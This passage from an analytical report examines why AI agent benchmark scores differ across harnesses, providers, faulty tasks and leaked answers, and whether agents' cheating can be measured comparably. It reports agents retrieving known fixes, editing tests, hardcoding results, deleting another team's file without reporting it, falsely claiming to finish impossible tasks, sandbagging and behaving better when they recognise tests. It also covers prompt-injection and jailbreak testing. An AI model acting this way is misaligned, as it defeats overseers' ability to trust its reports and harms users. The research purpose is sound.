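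Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources so that the team could choose settings that did not affect the scores. Terminal-Bench also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

### Time limits and slow harnesses

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that time limits had a larger effect than memory on Terminal-Bench 2.1. More than half of all failed runs had run out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, although the two harnesses ran different models.

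They also found that the time limit explained much of the gap between two harnesses. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had mostly made these models slower, which caused them to fail tasks by running out of time.

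Some of the differences between harnesses in the last section may therefore partly reflect speed, and could shrink on a benchmark with an eight-hour limit. But a generous limit hides differences in speed, which may still matter to a company that pays for an agent's time.

A time limit also makes the score depend on how quickly the model's provider responds. Anthropic has noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because its API is slower when busy, although it has not measured this formally. A token limit avoids this problem but penalises models that write more.

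### The service that supplies the model

Testers usually reach a model through an API, and several companies may host the same open-weight model. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs for each model-provider pair. Every model's score varied with the provider.

The causes were mostly mundane. Some providers refused requests because Epoch AI had sent too many, and others returned empty or incomplete answers. A few set lower limits on answer length than they advertised. When Epoch AI reached Amazon Bedrock through the intermediary OpenRouter, the reasoning effort setting did not arrive correctly, so gpt-oss-120B performed the same at all three levels.

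Such faults can affect an agent test more because each run makes many requests. If one request in a thousand fails and the harness doesn't retry, a run of 100 requests has about a 10% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

The choice of API can affect scores even when nothing fails. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its Responses API. MiniMax, another model developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own API and the standard format that most providers support. Both companies have a reason to promote their own APIs, but the ARC-AGI-3 results show that preserving a model's reasoning between requests can have a large effect.

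Epoch AI's comparison probably overstates the problem for careful testers. Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries, but it normally resolves such errors before publishing benchmark results. Newer models had more trouble than established ones, and testers want to publish results soon after a release. Testers can compare early results with published scores or use the developer's own API as a reference, though those with private tasks may not want to send them to the developer.

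### Faulty tasks and their repair

Task quality affects whether testers' scores are comparable. Two testers who use the same faulty tasks will make the same mistakes, but testers repair tasks at different times and in different ways, and the faults don't affect all agents equally.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist helps developers look for such faults. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) divide them into two main kinds, failures of task validity and failures of outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity if only agents with the ability it is meant to measure can solve its tasks. It has outcome validity if a pass from the grader means the agent succeeded. The checklist also covers reporting.

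The team applied its checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven, and weak reporting in all ten. τ-bench, for example, includes impossible airline requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned empty responses passed these tasks and scored 38% overall, better than a GPT-4o agent. Using the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%.

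Developers have responded by releasing repaired benchmarks and building software to find faults. ServiceNow released an audited version of WebArena. An automated auditor led to a repaired ScienceAgentBench, and scores changed by between −1.9 and +2.0 points in the examples published in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026). Another auditor, described in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), independently found 14 of 21 problems that Terminal-Bench's maintainers were fixing and flagged 11 more tasks.

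Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows why one check before release isn't enough. Its developers had reviewed the tasks by hand and with language models, and had tested them for exploits. Within months, users had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues combined these reports with saved trajectories, automated checks and human review, and found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Some tasks had more than one kind:

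- In 16 tasks, the instructions and tests disagreed. One grader required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, but the instructions didn't mention this.
- Twelve tasks had broken because outside software, websites or data had changed.
- Eight had too little memory, time or processing power, or some other fault in the environment.

Most scores were higher on the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. The largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Terminal-Bench (2026). Across 19 agents, the rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 still climbed three places, so the repairs affected comparisons between closely ranked agents.

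Most of the improvement came from five tasks, whose pass rates rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mainly because the old graders had rejected valid solutions. These five tasks add about 3.4 points to the average agent's score on the full benchmark, and all 28 repairs together add about 4.2. Some repairs lowered scores. For example, the pass rate on the overfull-hbox task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the old grader had lacked the data it needed to reject bad answers.

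Two teams can also repair the same benchmark differently. The AI company Z.ai had already corrected the instructions for 11 of the 28 tasks in its own Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified. When instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai changed the instructions to match the tests, which can give the agent part of the answer. Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Z.ai also made changes to suit Claude Code, and its environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Readers need to know which repaired version a tester used, as well as the official version number.

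### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, even though developers had screened its tasks. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the remaining tasks.

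In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details specific to one solution. One task, for instance, was to change how the program Pylint draws diagrams, but the tests required a function called get_annotation that wasn't mentioned in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. It used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and for some tasks each of the three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the task description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't require, and the model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added it in a later version. Changing the harness can't remove this advantage, because the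 knowledge is in the model.

OpenAI no longer recommends SWE-bench Pro either, and considers about 30% of its tasks broken. The best score was 80.3%, which means an agent passed some of those broken tasks, so some tests must be too lenient. An independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that many of the tests barely checked the required feature.

Strict and lenient tests push scores in opposite directions, so the total score can look reasonable even when many individual results are wrong. METR measured the leniency of SWE-bench Verified by asking four maintainers from three of its software projects to review 296 repairs written by AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs that the projects had used, and after adjusting for this strictness, their acceptance rate for the AI repairs was about 24 percentage points lower than the automated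 score. Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, so the maintainers were also applying a broader standard than the tests.

METR found valid repairs that the grader had wrongly rejected in only one of 27 tasks. This finding and OpenAI's audit can both be right, although they seem to conflict, because METR judged particular repairs while OpenAI judged whether the tests were fair. When an agent writes a bad repair for a task with unfair tests, the grader is right to reject the repair even though the tests are flawed.

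### Answers within the agent's reach

Not every tester blocks the web and the later project history, where agents can find the known fixes for SWE-bench tasks. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the coding-tool company Cursor had a second model read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The second model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix.

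Cursor then deleted the project history and blocked network access, apart from allowing agents to download software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The results on SWE-bench Multilingual show how this affects rankings:

| Model and effort setting | Answers in reach | Answers blocked |
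|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 fell from about 15 points to 6. Composer 2.5 went from 3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to more than 4 behind. Cursor sells coding tools and prefers its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in showing that public ones are unreliable. But it also reported the largest drop for its own model, which makes the result more credible.

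If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieved answers, those answers accounted for about 55 of its 87 points. But its score fell by only 14 points when Cursor blocked access, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

Leakage can differ between testers who use the same harness, because the answers leak from the task environment. CAIS found agents looking up fixes during its SWE-bench Pro tests in Terminus-2. It hid the project history and blocked GitHub in its own copy of the tasks, but warned that the official Harbor version might still be unpatched. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the AI company Poolside found similar vulnerabilities in the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used.

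SWE-bench has since removed the later history from its official containers, but old copies remain in use, and Cursor's were older than the fix. Other developers have released hardened versions of SWE-bench Pro, including *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) and SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes as removing leftover history and hidden tests. As with Terminal-Bench, several repaired versions now have nearly the same name.

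Some testers have changed benchmarks. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the switch raised Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73.

### How many repetitions a three-point gap needs

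Even if two testers matched everything so far, an unchanged agent would score differently from one repetition of a benchmark to the next. Suppose a tester wants to know whether two agents are really 3 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of repetitions each agent needs:

*n* ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × *σ* / *Δ*]²

Here *Δ* is the gap to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation of one agent's score between repetitions. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points, so:

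*n* ≥ 2 × (2.80 × 1.5 / 3)² = 3.92

At the median standard deviation, detecting a three-point gap between two agents would take four repetitions of the full benchmark per agent, or 4,000 runs in total. At the largest standard deviation, 1.8 points, it would take six repetitions per agent. Detecting a one-point gap would take 36 per agent at the median. With only one repetition each, two equally good agents would score at least three points apart about 16% of the time.

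Repetition doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, however. An agent might lead on these 500 tasks and trail on 500 similar ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two sources:

Variance of the score = (*B* + *W* / *R*) / *N*

*N* is the number of tasks and *R* the number of repetitions. *B* measures how much the chance of success varies between tasks, and *W* measures how much results vary when the agent repeats the same task. Raising *R* shrinks only the second term.

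In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' harnesses, for example, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between repetitions. The formula gives a standard error of about 2.1 points after one repetition and 1.7 after four, and unlimited repetitions would lower it only to about 1.5. A comparison of two agents on the same tasks is usually more precise than these figures suggest, because a hard task tends to lower both scores.

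Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs of each. They could not reliably separate 12 of the 15 pairs of models ranked next to each other, and more repetition would have narrowed the margins of error by at most 23%. Their models answered in a single step. Agents may vary more between runs, so repetition could help them more.

Small benchmarks make the problem worse. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, which uses 89 tasks and five runs of each, the first and third entries scored 83.4% ± 2.2 and 80.4% ± 2.3. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is √(2.2² + 2.3²) ≈ 3.2 points, slightly more than the 3-point gap.

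A team that tests agents on one task of its own faces much more noise. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of harness and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Comparisons based on three runs favoured the weaker combination 28% to 44% of the time. A team would need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each harness to tell them apart reliably.

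Tests of stronger models may need fewer repetitions. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose software failures, Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three identical tests with a weaker model. With that model, agents succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 32% to 36% of cases, compared with 7% to 8% for a stronger model. A tester could run a small pilot to measure *σ* for their agents before deciding how many repetitions to run.

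The table lists typical or reported sizes for each source of difference. Several are among the largest published, and they overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate how much two careful testers' results are likely to differ.

| Source of difference | Size | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and processor limits | 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0; 1.5 on SWE-bench | Set the guaranteed allocation and the limit separately, and publish both |
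| Time limits | Up to 25 points of the gap between two harnesses | Allow enough time that few runs hit the limit, or limit tokens instead |
| API and provider | 3 to 23 points, by developers' own figures | Name the provider and API, and reproduce a known score first |
| Faulty tasks and graders | About 4 points on average and up to 12 after the Terminal-Bench repairs | Keep auditing after release, and state the exact version |
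| Answers within reach | Under 1 to 21 points | Remove later project history, restrict the network and read trajectories |
| Answers learned in training | No reliable estimate | Use new or private tasks |
| Luck between repetitions | Standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified | Repeat the benchmark, about four times for a 3-point gap |
| Choice of tasks | Standard error of about 1.5 points with 500 tasks, in the example above | Use more tasks, and compare agents task by task |

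## Whether agents' conduct can be measured by a common protocol

Evaluators who controlled for everything in the last section could compare most capability scores fairly well, but would still struggle to compare conduct. Success in a capability test is usually clearly defined, for example as getting a broken program to work again, and one genuine success shows that the agent can do the task. A conduct test estimates how often an agent does something its users wouldn't want, such as cheating, lying or exceeding its permissions. The tester has to decide which acts count, which situations to test and who judges the trajectories. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

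OpenAI's playbook leaves open which harness to use when testing for misaligned tendencies. A typical harness helps a tester estimate how often bad conduct happens in ordinary use, while a harness designed to provoke such conduct shows whether it can happen at all. OpenAI also notes that harnesses for longer runs may change which unintended behaviours evaluators need to look for.

### What counts as cheating

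Evaluators have no agreed list of bad acts. In one test by the AI safety company Gray Swan, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives this as an example of what Gray Swan calls reward hacking, which includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

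Other evaluators might classify the same run differently:

- METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a test result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task disallows. The deletion would count only if the task ruled it out.
- AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers any shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, whether or not the agent meant to deceive anyone. The deletion would probably count if the file was outside the task's scope.
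- Apollo Research looks for "covert action", in which a system strategically misrepresents, omits or conceals information that users or developers would consider important. The missing report might count, but the deletion alone would not.
- Kapoor and colleagues, who run HAL, check separately for broken instructions and for shortcuts such as looking up answers. The deletion might fit neither category if no instruction prohibited it.

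Evaluators also differ on whether failed attempts to cheat count as cheating. AISI counts them, while the US centre CAISI reports them separately. In CAISI's logs from 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o4-mini passed five by writing code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault. CAISI also recorded eight cases of o4-mini editing the tests. The edits never worked because the grader restores the tests. Counting only successes gives a cheating rate of 1.0%. Including the edits would raise it to 2.6% if all 13 cases were on different tasks.

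The published figures therefore measure different things. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios use 11 environments and Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

| Evaluator | Setting | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks | Length of task the agent can handle, with cheating scored as failure | GPT-5.4: about 6 hours, down from about 13 |
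| AISI | Cyber tasks with a hidden string to find | Share of runs with at least one attempt to cheat | Above zero for every model tested |
| Apollo Research | A test that gives the model a reason to score badly | Share of runs in which the model's reasoning shows it suspects a test | GPT-5.5: 52%, against 0% without that reason |
| Gray Swan | 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks | Share of runs with cheating, averaged over scenarios | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
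| Kapoor and colleagues | Saved runs from existing benchmarks | Number of times agents found a benchmark's answers online | Eight on one benchmark |

Apollo's 52% isn't comparable to Gray Swan's 62.8% because it isn't a rate of bad conduct. METR's figure measures ability, corrected for cheating. AISI and Gray Swan both report cheating rates, but they use different tasks and definitions.

### One model with three time horizons

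METR mainly aims to measure ability, but it also has to decide how to score cheating. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs an agent six times on each task. It then uses a curve that predicts success from how long a task takes a human expert, and finds the task length at which predicted success is 50%. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag possible reward hacks, and several people review the flagged runs before METR finalises the scores.

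Suppose an agent attempts a 16-hour task six times, succeeding honestly twice, cheating three times and failing once. Its success rate is 2/6 (33%) if the cheating runs count as failures, 2/3 (67%) if they are excluded, and 5/6 (83%) if they count as successes. Whether the agent scores above or below 50% on this task therefore depends only on the scoring rule.

For GPT-5.4, reviewing the apparent successes roughly halved the estimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whose detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness, the scoring rule mattered even more:

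| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can understate ability, because an agent may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly, as Claude Opus 4.8 often seems to have done on SWE-bench Pro. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its longest tasks.

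The adjustment is also a poor measure of conduct, because an agent that cheats only on tasks it would otherwise fail gets the same adjusted time horizon as an honest agent of equal ability.

### How the choice of scenarios sets the rate

An overall cheating rate is an average over different kinds of scenario:

*R* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Here *p*₁ is the model's cheating rate in the first kind of scenario and *w*₁ is that kind's share of the test. Suppose model A cheats in 40% of runs when a task is impossible and in 2% when a permission restriction blocks it, while model B's rates are 10% and 20%. If 80% of the scenarios are impossible tasks, A's overall rate is 32.4% and B's is 12%. If only 20% are, A's rate is 9.6% and B's is 18%. Which model ranks as cheating more therefore depends on the mix of scenarios.

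Apollo's results for GPT-5.5, published in OpenAI's system card for the model, show how much an agent's rate of deception can vary between tests. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4, but it showed no deceptive actions in any of Apollo's other tests of covert action. A tester who used only the impossible task would report a rate of 29%, while adding nine tests with no deception would lower the average to 2.9%.

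Gray Swan's average can hide the same kind of pattern. With 25 equally weighted scenarios, an agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, the same as an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company whose work resembles that one scenario would have far more reason to avoid the first agent. Publishing a separate rate for each scenario would help buyers see the difference.

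Small details within a scenario also affect how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents that could see records of their teammates' work. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, only 2% of those without a cheating neighbour cheated. A benchmark designer could therefore get a very low or very high cheating rate from the same models by changing what the agents see first.

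The prompt has a similar influence. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that goals in the system prompt significantly changed how often GPT-5 deceived. METR believes that prompts in the harness and the exact wording of tasks can affect cheating rates. A shared list of scenarios would therefore need to specify the exact wording of the instructions.

### Who judges the trajectories

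Capability can often be graded by checking a file or a database, but deciding whether an agent cheated usually requires reading the record of what it did. Kapoor and colleagues used Transluce's Docent to apply written criteria to 1,634 runs from 36 combinations of model and harness. On AssistantBench, a web-research benchmark, they found eight cases in which agents had located the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face or in a research paper. On two science benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

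HAL's logs also contained harmful mistakes, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. Web benchmarks usually give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details. To measure conduct, an evaluator has to decide how much worse the leak is, and no standard scale exists for that.

The team checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand, which shows how often Docent's flags were right but not how much it missed. AISI also tested its automated judge on known cases of cheating to estimate how many it missed, and treats its published rates as lower bounds.

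A judge's errors matter most for well-behaved agents. If *p* is the true cheating rate, *d* the share of cheating runs the judge catches and *f* the share of honest runs it wrongly flags, the measured rate is:

*M* = *dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

If a judge catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs, an agent that cheats in 60% of runs gets a measured rate of 54.8%, which is close enough for most purposes. An agent that cheats in 1% of runs gets a measured rate of 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of its flagged runs are honest. Human review can remove the false alarms, but reviewers may disagree about what counts as cheating.

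Chance also affects comparisons between low rates. Gray Swan lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%. With 500 independent runs per model, a true rate of 1% would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so chance could explain the 0.3-point difference between them. The gap between either model and Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, would still be clear.

Judges may also have unequal evidence about different companies' models. AISI examined how models reason about cheating, but left out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it didn't have full access to their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote reasoning for the action that AISI classified as cheating. Asking the models afterwards didn't solve the problem, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

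*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in command-line tasks, so software can record when an agent takes one and no judge is needed. This is the most promising way to get a repeatable cheating rate, because two testers can apply exactly the same rule. But the method detects only the planted shortcuts, and an agent that ignores those may still invent others.

### Agents that recognise a test

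Agents may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reports that removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it.

Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of the runs it recognises as tests and in 10% of all other runs. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured rate is 5.5%. If a later version recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, although it still cheats 10% of the time in ordinary work. Two evaluators with equally good definitions and judges could get different rates because one built more convincing scenarios.

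Apollo measures this awareness by grading the model's written reasoning. Across its tests of GPT-5.5, 22.1% of samples showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. The 52% in the table comes from Apollo's test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In some of those runs, GPT-5.5 called the test a "sandbagging/deception eval".

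The control runs showed no such signs, so the incentive to score badly probably made the test recognizable. This is hard to fix because a test for sandbagging has to give the model some reason to sandbag.

A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to whether it is aware of being tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. Apollo, quoted by Forkast, cautions that the newer model may be less aware of being tested, or its awareness may be less visible. Forkast favours the second explanation because, at the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol thought about how it would be graded more often than its predecessor did. This supports Forkast's explanation but doesn't establish it, since a model can think about its grade without suspecting that its honesty is being tested.

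Evaluators have not agreed on how much a model's awareness of being tested makes a conduct test uninformative. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ivanov quotes Anthropic's account of that decision, which mentions evaluation awareness as a reason. In May, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, but still published findings on that model.

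The UK AI Security Institute built simulated coding sessions that models could barely distinguish from real use of Claude Code, at least on standard tasks. It found no sabotage of research by the four models it tested. This result is more informative than one from an obvious simulation, but building such sessions takes real usage data that many evaluators don't have.

### Shared tools and joint tests

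Several benchmarks let different teams run the same kind of conduct test, though each covers only part of the problem. AgentHarm, released in 2024 by Gray Swan, AISI and others, has 110 malicious tasks, such as committing fraud with simulated tools. It measures whether an agent refuses and, if it doesn't, how well it completes the task. AgentDojo, from researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere, hides malicious instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads during ordinary work. A program, rather than a judge, then checks whether the agent followed them.

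Both are public and run in Inspect, which makes them the closest thing to common tests of agent safety. But they cover how agents respond to malicious people, so neither measures how often an agent cheats when nobody asks it to.

Anthropic's open-source tools Petri and Bloom cover a wider range of behaviour. In Petri, released in October 2025, an auditor model starts from a short description of a situation, then plays the user and simulates the tools for the model being tested. A third model, the judge, scores the conversation. Bloom, released two months later, starts from a description of a behaviour, generates many scenarios and estimates how often the behaviour appears. Two teams using the same tool can get different rates if they choose different descriptions, auditors or judges.

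Governments have also tested agents jointly. In a 2025 exercise, members of the international network of AI institutes tested two models for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with two other models as judges. People then reviewed the runs and could see the judges' assessments, which may have made them agree with the judges more often. The exercise was mainly about testing methods, and the network's July 2026 guidance still doesn't cover conduct.

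In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. This outside check could reveal problems that a model's developer had missed, but it wasn't a common protocol because the companies used different scenarios and judges. Each company had also developed its tests while working mainly with its own models. The results therefore couldn't support a reliable ranking of the two companies.

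AISI and Gray Swan instead ran a public competition. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to provoke 44 harmful behaviours in 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times, or in 3.4% of attempts. Everyone attacked the same anonymous models, so the models' results are roughly comparable. The overall success rate would be hard to reproduce, though, because it depends on the participants' skill and persistence.

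### Public, private and generated scenarios

Results from public scenarios are the easiest to compare and check. Efroni released every environment and trajectory from Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, so outsiders can rerun the tests or dispute a result. But developers can train on public scenarios, deliberately or by accident. A model may then behave well in those scenarios without becoming more honest elsewhere, or may recognise them as tests.

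Fixed attacks also become outdated. When the US AI Safety Institute tested a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent on AgentDojo tasks in January 2025, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while a newly developed one succeeded 81% of the time. Testing with only the existing attack would have greatly overestimated the agent's resistance.

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they don't enter training data, but this also prevents outsiders from examining a run and deciding whether it deserved the label "cheating". The scenarios aren't completely secret, since testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer.

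Generated scenarios are harder to memorise, but each new set is slightly different. If a model's cheating rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over 25 random scenarios has a standard error of 4 points (20/√25) from the choice of scenarios alone. With 400 scenarios, the standard error falls to 1 point. Results from generated tests can therefore be comparable if each set is large and every tester uses the same generator, but replacing the model that writes the scenarios could shift all the rates.

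I think the best way to compare models is a large hidden set of scenarios run by an independent organisation. The organisation could publish its definitions, the judge's instructions, a few examples and a rate for each scenario, then release old scenarios when it replaces them. Planted shortcuts would provide some results that don't depend on a judge. Rates within one test would be comparable, though they might still differ from rates in ordinary use.

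In a 2026 progress report, METR says that when judging risk it put little weight on benchmarks of agents' tendencies and relied more on incidents, companies' training incentives and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* sorts cases by how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived people. Incidents from real work avoid the artificiality of a test, but they don't give a comparable rate either. Companies reported some of them to METR privately, and a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

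## Why companies and research groups keep different methods

Testers could remove some of the differences described so far by recording more settings or loosening memory limits. Many other differences persist because people have reasons to test differently. Company announcements, published access terms and a survey document some of these reasons. Other reasons, especially commercial ones, are inferences from how companies behave.

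### Different users need different answers

No single protocol meets the needs of buyers, attackers, developers and academics. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task on 20% of its attempts. A buyer who runs it once per job will see it fail four times out of five. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts and recognise a success has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A developer deciding whether to release the agent may mainly want to know whether the previous version succeeded 15% or 25% of the time in the same product. An academic may want a fixed setup that other researchers can repeat in two years.

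OpenAI recommends a different harness for each kind of claim. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* also describes "open-ended testing where outside teams apply their own methods". For GPT-5, these teams examined long autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory experiment planning, and cyberattacks. Choosing their own methods may help them find problems that OpenAI's tests miss, but it doesn't push them towards a common protocol.

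For some questions, evaluators have no settled method to standardize. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues this about the risk that humans lose control of AI. Companies don't make structured, standardized claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. They do publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on the benchmarks. Adopting an official protocol now might therefore lock in a weak test. This is a good reason for variety in tests of conduct, but a much weaker one for coding tests, where evaluators mostly agree on what counts as success.

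### How teams that deploy agents test them

Organisations that use agents often don't run benchmarks at all. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study that ran from April to November 2025, draws on interviews with 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and six with pilots, and on 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Its main results are based on the 86 responses that described agents in production or pilot use.

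People were the main evaluators for 74% of the deployed agents, and 75% of teams used no formal benchmark. They relied instead on expert feedback or A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions of a product.

Pan and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of suitable benchmarks and the difficulty of making new ones. The agents worked in 26 domains, most commonly finance, technology and corporate services. One prepared requests for insurance approval for clinicians, and its owners would learn very little from a SWE-bench score. The agents also did shorter jobs than those in most benchmarks. In 68% of cases they took at most ten steps before a person intervened, while some coding leaderboards allow 250.

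The teams' engineers also chose models by testing, trying the most powerful ones available to them on their own work and keeping whichever did best. A team that already does this has little need for a ranking produced under a common protocol, which may be partly why buyers haven't demanded one.

Existing agents can also make change difficult. Some teams told the researchers that their harnesses, prompts and evaluations were so closely fitted to one model that a newer model could break the agent, so they kept older models running alongside the new ones. Such a team might also have to rebuild much of its own testing to adopt a standard test.

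The figures are rough. The researchers found many participants through their own networks and events, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Several survey questions drew only 53 to 69 answers, which gives a result of 74% a margin of error of 10 to 12 percentage points from chance alone. Agents have also improved a great deal since 2025, so the ten-step figure in particular may be out of date.

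### Companies test the products they sell

Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, so each has a legitimate reason to test its models in its own product. OpenAI gives this reason when it asks outside evaluators for a Codex baseline.

Companies also seem to prefer setups that show their models at their best, although they don't say so. OpenAI put the highest of GPT-6 Astra's six adapted ARC-AGI-3 scores on its launch page. The company had also investigated the official harness after an earlier model scored badly.

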